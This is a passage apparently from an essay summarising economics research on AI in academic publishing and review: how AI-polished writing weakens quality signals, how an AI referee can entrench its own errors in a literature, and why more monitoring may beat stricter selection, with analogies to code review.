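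Achim cites some evidence that this has begun. More sophisticated writing was associated with a lower chance of publication among papers written with help from language models, but a higher chance among other papers. In the model, making papers easier to produce does not cause this harm if the editor can observe quality directly. Reducing the effort needed for preliminary checks that reveal quality would therefore help more than an equal reduction in the effort of writing.

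Using AI as the judge can also destroy information. In another part of Kuhle's paper, an AI summarises the majority view of a literature in which some papers repeat that AI's answer. If the independent papers are right 80% of the time, the majority is still right when the AI is wrong, as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers repeat its answer. If an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with it but only half of those that disagree, that limit drops to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of those that disagree, the summary repeats the AI's mistake even when no paper has copied it. The model is deliberately simple, but a project that lets one AI both write and review its code could have a similar problem.

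*Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models authors, reviewers and editors who all adapt to AI. Once AI-assisted reviewing is common, it recommends more monitoring and less strict selection, even though AI makes weak papers look better. A high bar encourages authors to put more effort into polish, which AI has made easy to produce. A maintainer might similarly accept more small, tested changes and check a random sample of them closely, instead of asking every sender for a longer explanation.
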